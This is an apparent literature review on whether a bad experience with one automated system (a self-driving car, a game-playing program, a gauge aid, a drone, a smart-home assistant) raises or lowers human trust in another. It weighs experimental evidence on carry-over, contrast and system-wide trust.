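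Jin and colleagues may have encouraged their participants to group the machines together. The information sheet defined cyber-physical systems and gave autonomous vehicles and industrial robots as examples, but didn't mention power plants. If the shared label had led people to group the machines, carry-over should have been more likely for the assembly line than for the power plant. The only clear difference in the final scores was for the assembly line, and it was in the opposite direction to carry-over. Participants had read the definition a week earlier, though, so it may have had no effect.

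Inclusion also depends on why people think the example came to mind. They normally assume that their thoughts are a response to the thing in front of them, but if they suspect an outside influence, they try to discount it and may overcorrect. In one experiment that Bless and Schwarz describe, people learned words and later formed an impression of a stranger. Their impression moved towards the words' meaning, but moved away from it if the researchers reminded them of the words beforehand. A participant who thinks "I'm probably still annoyed about those cars" could likewise rate the assembly line too generously. This contrast effect would come from overcorrection and might disappear outside a study, where people aren't trying to guess the researchers' purpose.

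People's answers also depend on what they have already said, because they try not to tell someone the same thing twice. When a survey asked about marriage before life in general, the correlation between the two answers was 0.67, against 0.32 in the opposite order, because people had counted their marriage as part of their life. When the survey introduced the two questions together, the correlation dropped to 0.18, apparently because people took the second question to mean the rest of their life. Someone who has already told a researcher what they think of self-driving cars might similarly leave cars out when the same researcher asks about automation in general.

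The model also allows for experience with one machine to have no effect on trust in another. People judge a child's height against other children, so having just met a basketball player makes little difference. Likewise, if they judge an assembly line's reliability against that of other assembly lines, the car is irrelevant. Even a suitable comparison may go unused if it seems to fall outside the task. Bless and Schwarz cite a study in which handling a heavy weight made other weights seem lighter, but moving an equally heavy tray out of the way did not. Jin and colleagues gave people the same 18 statements about both machines, which would have made the car seem part of the task, more like one of the weights than like the tray.

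#### Why the direction might change once the machine starts

Timing also matters because, as Bless and Schwarz argue, people who know little about an individual judge that person by the category. A corrupt politician therefore lowers trust in little-known politicians, who share the damage to the group, and raises trust in well-known ones, whom people can compare with the corrupt one.

Before the second video, people know few details about an assembly line, as with the little-known politician. If they see the car and the line as part of one category, a bad car should lower their trust in the category and therefore in the line. Half an hour of footage supplies details, and people can then compare the line with the car. The model can therefore predict carry-over at the start of a session and contrast at the end. The similar starting scores in the car-video experiment are only weak evidence against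 the predicted carry-over.

The size of either effect should depend on what else comes to mind. Adding questions about work and leisure to the marriage survey reduced the correlation between marital satisfaction and life satisfaction from 0.67 to 0.43, because people were no longer thinking only about marriage. A failing car should have less influence on an engineer who can think of dozens of other machines than on someone who has hardly thought about automation.

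The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can explain a fall in trust by saying that people included the car, and a rise by saying that they used it as a standard. Bless and Schwarz concede that a given influence can't always be traced to one of their deciding questions. To test the model properly on machines, researchers would have to change how people group them and predict beforehand which way trust will move. They might, for example, describe a car and an assembly line as products of one "autonomy platform" or of separate industries.

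### Low expectations and a pleasant surprise

Expectations can also produce contrast. A bad car makes people expect less of the next machine, and when that machine works well, the surprise makes them trust it more than they would have otherwise.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research in which people's expectations of imperfect AI strongly influenced how satisfied they were with it and how useful they found it. This makes the account plausible, but satisfaction isn't the same as trust, since someone can be pleased that a cheap drill works and still not expect it to last.

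There is also a difficulty with the arithmetic. Low expectations normally hold a final judgement down, as in the example where one person ended at 84% and another at 88%. For contrast, the surprise has to outweigh this. Suppose that w is the weight people still give to their earlier expectation, and that they add k points of trust for every point by which the machine beats it. Then:

final advantage of the low-expectation group = (k − w) × starting gap

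With the weight of one quarter used above, a contrast effect appears only if k is more than 0.25. If k is 0.4, a starting gap of 15 points produces a contrast effect of just over 2 points. The final difference would be as large as the starting gap only if each point of surprise added more than a point of trust.

This makes violated expectations a poor explanation for the assembly-line result. The account requires trust to fall before people see the second system. Jin and colleagues could have missed a starting gap of up to about 0.9 standard deviations, but the final gap was roughly 1.5. With those figures, k would have to be nearly 2. Even if the true final gap was half as large, k would have to be about 1, which seems like a large reaction to an assembly line working normally.

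### The same belief, a different answer

Questionnaire ratings can show contrast even if trust hasn't changed, because people may hold the same beliefs as before but use the rating scale differently.

In a simple model of rating, a bad experience with one machine can raise the score of another without changing what people think of it. Suppose people give 1 to the worst machine they can think of, 5 to the best, and scores in proportion to everything between. If they think the worst machine deserves 50 out of 100 and the best deserves 90, an assembly line that deserves 70 scores 3. If a terrible car then lowers the worst to 10, the same assembly line scores 4. Over 18 statements rated this way, its total rises by 18 points.

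Psychologists have debated a similar idea in research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* describes the scale-distortion theory, which holds that the earlier number changes what values on the scale seem to mean without changing people's impression of the object. After someone thinks about 5 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems heavier than before. But scale distortion can't fully explain anchoring, because in *Anchoring without scale distortion* the anchor still affected estimates after people had answered twelve questions involving other values on the same scale.

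Bless and Schwarz note that experiments relying on people's explicit reports can't easily separate a change in perception from a change in reporting. Jin and colleagues measured trust only through various kinds of reports, so their data can't separate the two either. Asking people for a number of faults per thousand hours would help, since "reliably", like "tall", has no fixed meaning. But scale-distortion theory also applies to objective units such as pounds.

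A better test would put money at stake. After the second video, each participant could choose which of 100 parts from a simulated assembly line to inspect, paying 10 cents for each inspection and losing $1 for each faulty part they let through. Someone who cares only about the expected cost should inspect a part when they think the chance of a fault is above 10%, whatever they take "reliable" to mean. If seeing the bad cars raised trust, people who saw them should inspect fewer parts than people who saw a neutral video. If it only changed how people used the rating scale, the two groups should inspect the same number of parts despite giving different ratings.

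Comparisons may affect decisions as well as ratings. In *How are personality judgments made*, people rated the same person differently depending on how that person's behaviour ranked within a group. In simulated workplaces, the comparison group also changed the size of the bonuses they gave and whom they hired. However, a bonus partly reflects how someone compares with colleagues, and its size works somewhat like a rating scale. The inspection task avoids this problem by fixing the cost of each mistake.

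Researchers should also run the task before the second video. A scale shift should raise ratings as soon as people have an opinion of the assembly line, while carry-over should lower them. The two effects could cancel out, leaving groups with equal scores but different beliefs. People who had seen the bad cars would then buy more inspections despite giving the same ratings, which would mean that some carry-over occurred in the car-video experiment even though the starting scores were equal.

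### What each account predicts

The predictions below are for a bad first machine followed by a good second one, compared with seeing no first machine.

| Account | Ratings before the second machine works | Ratings after it works well | Reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category learning | Lower, or unchanged if the two share little | Gap narrows but doesn't reverse | Changes with belief |
| Trust transfer | Lower if the two seem tied, otherwise unchanged | Lower if the first impression lasts | Changes with belief |
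| Inclusion/exclusion | Lower if people judge it by a shared category | Higher if the first machine becomes the standard | Changes if perception does |
| Violated expectations | Lower | Higher if surprise outweighs the low expectation | Falls, then rises |
| Scale shift | Higher | Higher | Unchanged |

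## Other experiments in which a bad start raised later trust

People often judge things partly by what came just before. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) cite research on job interviews in which the two previous candidates accounted for up to 12% of the variation in ratings of the next one. A failing car could plausibly make an assembly line look better in the same way. But few experiments have tested this with machines, and some that seem to support it compare a machine with something else.

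### Programs that play video games

The closest match is a set of experiments on programs that play Atari games. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six trials. Each person watched two short videos and rated each performance from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The second video always showed a program of middling skill. One group first saw a beginner program, which reached about a tenth of the top score, another first saw an expert, and a control group first saw a middling program. The researchers used the control group's ratings of its first video as their baseline.

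This baseline, which the car-video experiment lacked, let Ramesh and colleagues separate the effect of a bad start from that of a good one. In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people who had seen the beginner rated the middling program above the baseline, and people who had seen the expert rated it below.

The reported statistics also show roughly how large the effect was. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other. Its statistic, U, here counts the pairs in which the control-group member gave the higher rating, with ties counting as half. The chance that a random person who saw the beginner first gives a higher rating than a random control-group member is therefore:

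chance = 1 − U / (n₁ × n₂)

This is 66% for Pong (1 − 418/(32 × 38)), 67% for Beam Rider and 69% for Breakout, where 50% would mean no effect. These are moderate effects, equivalent to about 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations if ratings followed a bell curve.

The car-video experiment compared a bad start with a good one, which should produce a bigger gap than comparing a bad start with none. Ramesh and colleagues report the same bad-versus-good comparison for one Pong trial. The result was 78%, or about 1.1 standard deviations, against roughly 1.5 for the assembly line. It would be odd for contrast to be stronger between two unlike machines a week apart than between two games of Pong a few minutes apart. Jin and colleagues used much longer videos and a longer questionnaire, which might explain some of the difference. Still, this is another reason to suspect the assembly-line figure is too high.

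In the same Pong trial, the researchers left the game score on the screen, so everyone could see how well the middling program was doing. People who had seen the beginner still rated the middling program more highly than the control group did (p < 0.0001). This looks more like a change in what people were willing to call "good" than in what they believed about the program, though some viewers may not have known what a good score was.

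The effect may also depend on how good the second program is. When the researchers replaced the middling Pong program with versions trained for longer, the 66% fell to about 62% and then to 56%, and the last figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). This might mean that contrast does little for a machine that works well, as the assembly line did, but the Breakout results are evidence against that. The control group already gave the middling Breakout program an average of 4.06 out of 5, yet the increase from seeing a beginner first was the largest of the three.

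This is good evidence that watching a poor automated system can raise ratings of a better one. The result held across three games, and the groups were larger than those in the car-video experiment. Each had 31 to 41 people after the researchers removed those who failed a comprehension check. But people rated performance rather than their trust, and they had nothing at stake. The two programs were also trained by the same method and played the same game, so viewers could hardly avoid comparing them, whereas they wouldn't have to compare an assembly line with a car.

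### Scandals and other politicians

The inclusion/exclusion model predicts that one bad example can make other individuals look better, and its best-known test concerns politicians. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, studied 32 students at the University of Mannheim who had no party preference. Half were asked at the start to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal somewhat like Watergate, and the other half were asked at the end. All the students rated the trustworthiness of politicians in general and of three well-known politicians who were not involved in the affair, from 1 to 11. Half rated politicians in general first, and half rated the three named politicians first.

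| What students rated | When | Scandal question last | Scandal question first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians in general | First | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three named politicians | First | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Three named politicians | Second | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Politicians in general | Second | 4.1 | 5.5 |

In the first ratings, thinking about the scandal lowered trust in politicians in general by 1.6 points (p < 0.05) and raised trust in the named politicians by 0.7 (p < 0.08). The rise is the contrast effect, and it misses the usual threshold for significance. There is stronger evidence that the scandal affected the two kinds of rating differently (p < 0.008), but that could be true even if it didn't raise trust in the named politicians.

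Each average comes from only eight people. By the approximation used for the car-video groups, a comparison between two groups of eight can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

The test statistics are also hard to reconcile with the averages. In an ordinary analysis of equal groups, F grows with the square of the difference, so the 1.6-point fall should have an F about five times that of the 0.7-point rise. Bless and Schwarz report 4.45 for the fall and 3.60 for the rise. An average of three ratings varies less than a single rating, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Otherwise, the rise is less certain than its p-value suggests.

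Students who had just given the named politicians high marks then rated politicians in general higher too, at 5.5 against 4.1 (p < 0.05). So the same scandal lowered trust in politicians in general when that question came first and raised it when it came second. Bless and Schwarz think that people based their second answer on their first.

The order of questions could matter just as much in research on machines. After seeing a car fail, someone who first says that automation in general is unreliable may rate the assembly line lower to be consistent, while someone who rates the assembly line first may rate it higher. In the car-video experiment, people rated the assembly line before watching the video. If they tended to stick to those ratings, the final scores would understate any contrast.

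Bless and Schwarz add that the bad example has to come to mind in a way that is relevant to trust. They would have expected no contrast if they had asked for Barschel's date of birth, because a birthday has nothing to do with trustworthiness. The car videos easily meet this condition, since half an hour of wrong turns makes people think about reliability. Bless and Schwarz also considered whether a politician who resembled the culprits might lose trust too. One of the three named politicians had been in at least two well-known scandals, but thinking about the Barschel affair affected his ratings no differently than the others'. With so few students, this is weak evidence that resemblance doesn't matter.

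A later experiment with 125 students, *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, again found that thinking of an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in other individual politicians. Both effects shrank when the researchers brought more politicians to mind. The evidence for the contrast effect therefore extends beyond the original 32 people. Political expertise also seems to change how a scandal affects young adults' judgements of politicians, according to Régner and Le Floch (2005) in *When political expertise moderates the impact of scandals*.

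Evidence from a real scandal gives less support to a contrast effect. *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) reports a panel study that questioned the same people more than once during an election campaign. A major scandal involving a candidate broke during the study, in the last phase of the campaign. Among the candidate's supporters, those who knew a lot about the scandal came to trust other politicians less, even if they hadn't turned against the candidate.

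This is carry-over, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory result. The inclusion/exclusion model predicts a fall in trust if people were thinking of other politicians as a group. The participants also differed, since Bless and Schwarz had left out anyone with a party preference. Still, the finding suggests that contrast is fragile outside the laboratory, where people aren't given a list of three names right after being reminded of a scandal.

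All these politicians also do roughly the same job. A local government scandal that changed trust in national politicians would be a slightly better parallel to a car and a power plant, but *Political Scandals and Vertical contagion* notes that there is little evidence on whether scandals spread between levels of government.

### When the user does badly

The phrase "contrast effect" also appears in research on how people adjust their trust in a single automated aid, but there the contrast is between the aid and its user. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, found that people gave an aid less credit for a correct recommendation if they were good at the task themselves.

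In the 2021 experiment, Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures and then gave them 40 memory tests. In each test, a person chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

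| User's first answer | Aid's recommendation | User's final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

When the aid was right and the user ended up with the correct answer, trust rose by 1.9 points if the user had first been wrong and by 1.2 if the user had been right all along (p < 0.001). When the aid failed and the final answer was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the user had first been right and by 4.2 if the user had been wrong, though this difference was less clear (p = 0.07).

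This effect loosely resembles the assembly-line result, in that one party's poor performance raised trust in another. Yang and colleagues call the effect irrational, but it may be fairly sensible. A picture the user got wrong was probably hard, so a correct recommendation for it is better evidence of the aid's ability. The recommendation is also more useful, because it can change the outcome. A car's failure, by contrast, doesn't show that an assembly line's work is hard or make that work more valuable.

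The aid's own failures lowered trust in it, as failures usually do. When the user was wrong both before and after the recommendation, a bad recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 4.2 points and a good one raised it by 1.6. At those rates, it would take nearly three good recommendations to make up for one bad one. By the end, average trust was about 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time and 82 for the one that was right 90% of the time.

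### Bad moods and unpleasant pictures

Ting Liao and Erin MacDonald, two engineers who worked together at Stanford, found that a bad mood can raise trust in a machine. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers study trust in autonomous products*, they showed people pictures meant to put them in a good, bad or neutral mood, then had them ask a smart speaker ten set questions. The speaker was switched off, and the answers came from recordings hidden underneath it. Some answers were more accurate or helpful than others. After each one, people reported how satisfied they were and whether the speaker had met their expectations. At the end, they said how much they trusted it.

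Among people who said the speaker had met their expectations, both good and bad moods led to more trust than a neutral mood did. Among those who found its answers unsatisfactory, mood made no difference. Liao and MacDonald had expected sad people to be more suspicious. Surprised, they repeated the experiment and got the same result, with 63 participants in total. They did not investigate the cause, but suggest that emotional people may be more tolerant of a product or feel more empathy with it.

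This result does not show that a bad experience with one machine raises trust in another that works well, because the bad start was only a set of pictures. The pictures gave people no information about any machine's reliability and no poor machine to compare the speaker with. The pattern also doesn't fit a contrast effect, which should have moved trust in opposite directions after good and bad starts. If strong feelings of any kind raise trust in a machine that works, the good-car and bad-car groups should both have trusted the machine more.

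Liao and MacDonald primed people's moods before separating out those who felt that the speaker had met their expectations. This adds some uncertainty, because mood may have affected who felt that way. If, say, only the most easily pleased people in the bad-mood group did, they might have trusted the speaker more in any mood. The groups were also small. The study spread 63 people over three moods, and leaving out the dissatisfied ones meant comparing groups of fewer than about 20 people on average.

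Rice, Trafimow and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior*, also began with positive or negative images. The images changed how much people trusted others, and they changed people's behaviour for an extended period. This suggests that earlier impressions can affect more than questionnaire answers. But looking at an image is very different from watching a machine fail for half an hour.

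### One machine that starts badly

Several recent experiments examine the order of people's experiences with a single machine, or their starting expectations of it. These experiments can't show spillover, but they show how long the effects of a bad start last once people have better evidence.

The effect of a bad start on self-reported trust may not last long. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 people watched 30 videos in which an automated car might need its driver to take over. Some participants began with too much trust in the car and others with too little. In both groups, reported trust soon adjusted to the system's accuracy, whether that was 70%, 80% or 95%. Their behaviour adjusted more slowly and still depended on whether they had begun with too much trust or too little. Jin and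 colleagues measured only reported trust, so they could have missed a lasting effect on behaviour.

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reported a similar result. The researchers changed how risky people thought an automated car was, which affected their trust before they experienced it. Afterward, the manipulation no longer had a significant direct effect on trust, while the car's errors clearly lowered trust. Early differences usually seem to fade like this, but in the car-video experiment they appeared only after the second video.

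*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a robot experiment published in November 2026, tested how the order of failures affects trust. Trust after one failure depended partly on how severe the previous failure had been. A severe failure lowered trust more when it followed a mild one, such as the robot freezing for a moment, which people often dismissed as "processing". After a severe failure, another failure still lowered trust, but it surprised people less because they already expected the robot to be unreliable. The severity of the previous failure had little apparent effect on how intelligent people thought the robot was.

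That resembles a contrast effect, in which a terrible first failure makes the next one seem less bad. But a smaller fall in trust doesn't mean trust is higher, because people who have already lost most of their trust in a robot have less to lose. They may still trust it less than people who have seen only a mild failure. The robot also never went from failing to working well, the order that matters for the assembly-line result.

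### Which experiments used two machines

Apart from the car-video experiment, only Ramesh and colleagues had people watch one automated system perform badly and then judge another. Their two systems were game-playing programs at different stages of training. The scandal studies compared politicians, the memory experiments compared an aid with its user, and Liao and MacDonald compared moods. The driving and robot experiments each used only one machine.

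Jin and colleagues appear to have run the only experiment since the start of 2025 that showed people a poor robot, vehicle or AI system and then a good one of a different kind. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites research in which people used several unrelated algorithms for tasks such as forecasting and categorising, and became less willing to use the others after one performed poorly.

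## Simulated control tasks with several automated devices

Researchers have often studied spillover by putting one person in charge of several automated devices and making one fail. The results conflict. People who ran a simulated factory mostly confined their distrust to the device at fault, but people who watched a panel of gauges also lost trust in automated aids that had made no mistakes.

### The milk plant

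Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Lee (2020) reprogrammed the plant for new experiments and describes how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a three-way valve then directs the milk according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk goes back to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the raw milk vat run dry, and can set the pump rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

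A control error made the pump deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display error made the screen show a different flow from the one delivered. In Lee's version, each error was either a constant 10% too high or random.

Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. The independent component seems to have been the valve, since Lee notes that the original experiment found no significant effect there. Operators' use of the automation closely followed their trust in it, and they did the job by hand when they distrusted it.

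Distrust may have spread within the pump partly because operators couldn't tell what was broken. Suppose an operator asks for 20 litres a second and the screen shows 22. Either the pump is delivering too much or the display is reading too high, so it makes sense to distrust both until the level in the vat shows which is wrong. After Lee's first experiment, nine of the twelve operators said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't explain how the control errors differed from the display errors. The valve has a separate job, and operators can judge it by where the milk goes.

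The finding that distrust did not spread to the valve is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on a non-significant result in a small group. Lee describes twelve operators as an enlarged number, which implies that Muir and Moray had fewer. If eleven people each rated the valve once with a good pump and once with a bad one, the approximation used for the car-video groups becomes 2.8/√11. The study could then reliably detect only an average shift of about 0.84 standard deviations of the individual shifts or more. It could easily have missed a modest spread of distrust to the valve.

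The "other systems" were probably other versions of the same plant. Lee followed the original procedure and had each operator run nine plants with different combinations of pump faults. The instructions warned operators that equipment problems in some plants could make the controls less effective. This gave them a good reason to judge each plant afresh, which people don't have when they watch a self-driving car fail and then see an assembly line.

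### What the replications retested

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed. Most of the replication testing concerned something other than spillover, so this record does not by itself show that the spillover finding failed.

Muir and Moray also reported that people's trust in the pump depended at first mainly on faith that it would cope with future situations, then on dependability (whether they could count on it), and finally on predictability. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) say that their earlier work failed to reproduce this sequence, and they set out to test it again. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, another paper on the reprogrammed plant, also examines which of these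 three qualities governs trust at the start.

Lee's thesis reports two experiments with the milk plant, the first with twelve male students and the second with twelve engineering students, half of them women. Lee left out three people from the first experiment and two from the second because they let the plant crash.

| Original finding | Retested by Lee? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control errors and display errors both lower overall trust in the pump | Yes | Only display errors clearly did |
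| Trust depends mainly on the pump's competence | Yes | Fulfilling its role in the plant usually mattered more |
| Trust rests on faith, then dependability, then predictability | Yes | Dependability mattered most at nearly every stage |
| Distrust spreads between the pump's functions | Yes | No in the first experiment, partly in the second |
| Distrust does not spread to the valve | No | |
| Distrust does not spread to other systems | No | |

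Lee dropped the questions about the valve because the original experiment had found nothing there. The replications therefore don't test whether distrust spreads to an independent component. Lee's analyses also don't test whether a faulty pump in one plant lowered trust in the next plant.

The experiments provide some evidence that distrust can spread from one function of the pump to another. In the second experiment, random display errors lowered trust in the display by about 15 points out of 100, from 75 to 60. They also lowered trust in the pump's control by about 12 points, from 81 to 69, even though the errors didn't affect how well the pump followed orders. The drop in trust in the control was more than three-quarters as large as the drop in trust in the display.

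The evidence for spread in the opposite direction, from control to display, is much weaker. Constant control errors lowered trust in the display from 71 to 64, and random control errors didn't lower it at all. Lee reports p = 0.01 for the effect of control errors, but a Bayes factor of 0.34. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there isn't, so this one slightly favours no effect. The Bayes factor for spread from display to control was 31. The first experiment found no significant effect of either kind of error when operators rated the control and the display separately, but only nine people were left in the analysis, so this isn't strong evidence that there is no effect.

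The replications also differed from the original in ways that could affect any of these results. Muir and Moray's operators left the pump on automatic about 12% of the time, compared with about 64% in Lee's first experiment and 27% in the second. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, or that the operators lacked confidence in their own control of the pump. Lee also lacked some of the original plant's settings and may have started the pump at a much lower rate.

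Lee and Moray's experiments from 1992 and 1994 are better evidence that distrust stays with the faulty component. As Lopez and colleagues describe them, operators ran a pasteurising plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly, and operators' trust in one could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

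### One bad gauge among good ones

The earliest opposing evidence came from experiments in which people watch gauges for readings that signal a fault. An automated aid for each gauge recommends whether to report a fault, and people can follow or ignore the recommendation. In Keller and Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), people monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight, and an unreliable aid for one gauge lowered trust in the perfect aid for the other.

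In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report that the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. They note as a limitation that there were only two gauges, so one bad aid made up half the system, and someone who learns that half a system is faulty might reasonably be careful with all of it.

Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, with one imperfect aid among three perfect ones. They removed the flying task, so people only had to watch the gauges. They also made the imperfect aid miss real faults rather than raise false alarms. System-wide trust still appeared. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) report that information and feedback about four aids improved people's overall performance.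 But people still largely treated the aids as one, judging by how often they agreed with each one.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, but the less accurate aid lowered trust in the others.

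This is surprising if people simply keep one average score for the whole panel. With n aids, of which one has reliability r and the rest are perfect, that average is:

average reliability = (r + 100 × (n − 1)) / n

With two aids and r at 75%, the average is 87.5%, so each perfect aid would lose 12.5 points. With four aids and r at 70%, each would lose 7.5 points, and with eight, fewer than 4. An effect that small should be hard to detect. People may have given failures more weight than successes, as participants did in Yang and colleagues' memory tests. Or a small loss of trust may have been enough to change their behavior, because someone who can't remember which of eight aids is faulty has a reason to check them all.

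Tunstall and colleagues also compared two kinds of mistake. The bad aid raised false alarms for some people and missed real faults for others. They measured both compliance, which is acting when an aid reports a fault, and reliance, which is leaving a gauge alone when its aid reports none. Both kinds of mistake reduced trust in the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more on both measures, even though one might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. False alarms may have had the larger effect because they are hard to overlook, whereas people notice a miss only if they check the gauge themselves or learn about it afterwards.

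Lopez and colleagues conclude from the research that system-wide trust can make people respond more slowly, check reliable devices more often and perform worse with them. Slower responses may not reflect distrust, though, because the bad gauge also takes up attention. A fall in agreement with the good aids is more convincing evidence, because busy people should be more likely to accept a recommendation without checking it. Workload would therefore tend to hide such a fall rather than cause it.

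Rice co-authored all the gauge experiments, so they aren't fully independent of one another. Lopez and colleagues report that other researchers have found the same pattern with drones that help people identify targets. In 2016, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people feedback on each component's performance. This stopped them from trusting every component equally, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the rest. In 2018, Kluck and colleagues gave some people four similar drones and others four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and distrust spread in both groups.

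### Fighter pilots

Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment that challenges these findings. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, and all the drones worked perfectly in the other two. The pilots had to watch the drones for errors, report anything unusual and choose one drone to strike a ground target.

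The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Lyons told Dolan that the researchers "found no evidence" of contamination between similar technologies, but added that the sample was small and that others should repeat the work. By the same approximation as before, an experiment with 13 people can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.78 standard deviations or more. The result is good evidence that distrust doesn't spread to every drone at nearly full strength, but weak evidence that it doesn't spread at all.

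The researchers emphasise the pilots' expertise, which may well explain the difference. But no students did the same task, so the difference could also come from the simulator or the task itself. A pilot who must report a misbehaving drone and then pick one for a strike has to keep track of which drone did what, while someone watching eight gauges can do reasonably well by being slightly suspicious of all of them.

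The pilots were also experts in flying fighters, not in these particular drones. If their experience helped, it may have given them a general habit of tracing a fault to its source. Lyons and colleagues tried to make the drones more distinct by giving them different names and suggesting they had different capabilities. This made no clear difference, but there was little spread of distrust from one drone to another for it to prevent.

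Workload was higher with the unreliable drone than with the reliable ones, so extra work doesn't automatically cause distrust to spread, at least among pilots like these. Pilots who trusted a drone more also reported less workload. Trust may reduce the effort of supervising a drone, but pilots could just as well trust a drone more because it is easier to supervise.

### One voice or four in a smart home

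Lopez and colleagues tested whether humanlike design could keep distrust from spreading. They asked 82 students to adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. Students could adjust each room's lights by hand with a slider or ask a voice assistant to do it. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice.

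The systems in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48 trials, the living-room system succeeded 60% of the time, while the others kept working perfectly. After each block, the students rated their trust in each room's system from 0 to 100.

| Room | Trust with one voice | Trust with four voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living room, which became unreliable | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 |
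| Bedroom | 45, then 68 | 46, then 42 |
| Kitchen | 46, then 65 | 45, then 43 |
| Dining room | 46, then 63 | 44, then 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one voice, trust in the living room fell and trust in every other room rose. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because one room's failure coincided with changes everywhere. But calling both this and the gauge result "system-wide" hides a difference in direction, since trust rose in the rooms that worked properly but fell in the perfect gauges. If the failure caused the rise, it was a contrast effect.

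It's unclear whether the failure caused this rise in trust. No group used a house in which every room kept working, so we can't know how trust would have changed over 48 more trials without a failure. The students had given perfect systems only about 45 points after the first block, so trust had plenty of room to rise as evidence built up. Lopez and colleagues consider this possibility but prefer the system-wide explanation.

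The missing group matters because its results could reverse the conclusion. If trust in the sound rooms would have risen by about 20 points anyway, the students with one voice showed no spillover, since their trust rose by about that much. The students with four voices showed carry-over, because the bad living room held their trust down. If trust would have stayed flat, the students with one voice showed contrast and the students with four voices showed no spillover. This second interpretation is closer to that of Lopez and colleagues.

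By the end, students who heard one voice trusted the rooms that worked properly about 23 points more than students who heard four voices did, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. One possible reason is that the assistant admitted it had not been able to adjust the living-room lights correctly. A single assistant that admits failure in one room may seem more believable when it reports success in another. With four assistants, the three in the working rooms had no failures to admit.

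The students' behaviour is harder to interpret. With one voice, their use of the automation in the sound rooms rose from about 34% of trials to about 51%. With four voices, it stayed at about 35%. This looks much like the pattern in the trust ratings, but Lopez and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of voices on use (p = 0.295). They tested whether the differences between rooms changed by different amounts in the two groups. They didn't directly test whether students with one voice increased their use of the automation in the sound rooms more than students with four.

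Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier example of contrast between devices. In a 2008 study by Ross, which used a military target-identification task, people considered a reliable subsystem more trustworthy when it was paired with an unreliable one. Ross also found that distrust spread differently in pairs of humans than in pairs of machines. Lopez and colleagues therefore suggest that one device might lower trust in another when they seem machinelike but not when they seem human. This doesn't explain their own results very well, since both versions of the house had human voices.

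### What could reconcile the results

Time spent with the system is a promising explanation for why only a few studies found component-specific trust. Lopez and Pak reviewed the research in 2020 and found that most studies used undergraduates with little experience of the system. According to Lopez and colleagues, only three studies, including both of Lee and Moray's, took place over several days, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust. Muir and Moray's operators also trained for at least seven sessions. In most of the other studies, people spent about an hour or less with the system, which may not be long enough to form a separate opinion of each device.

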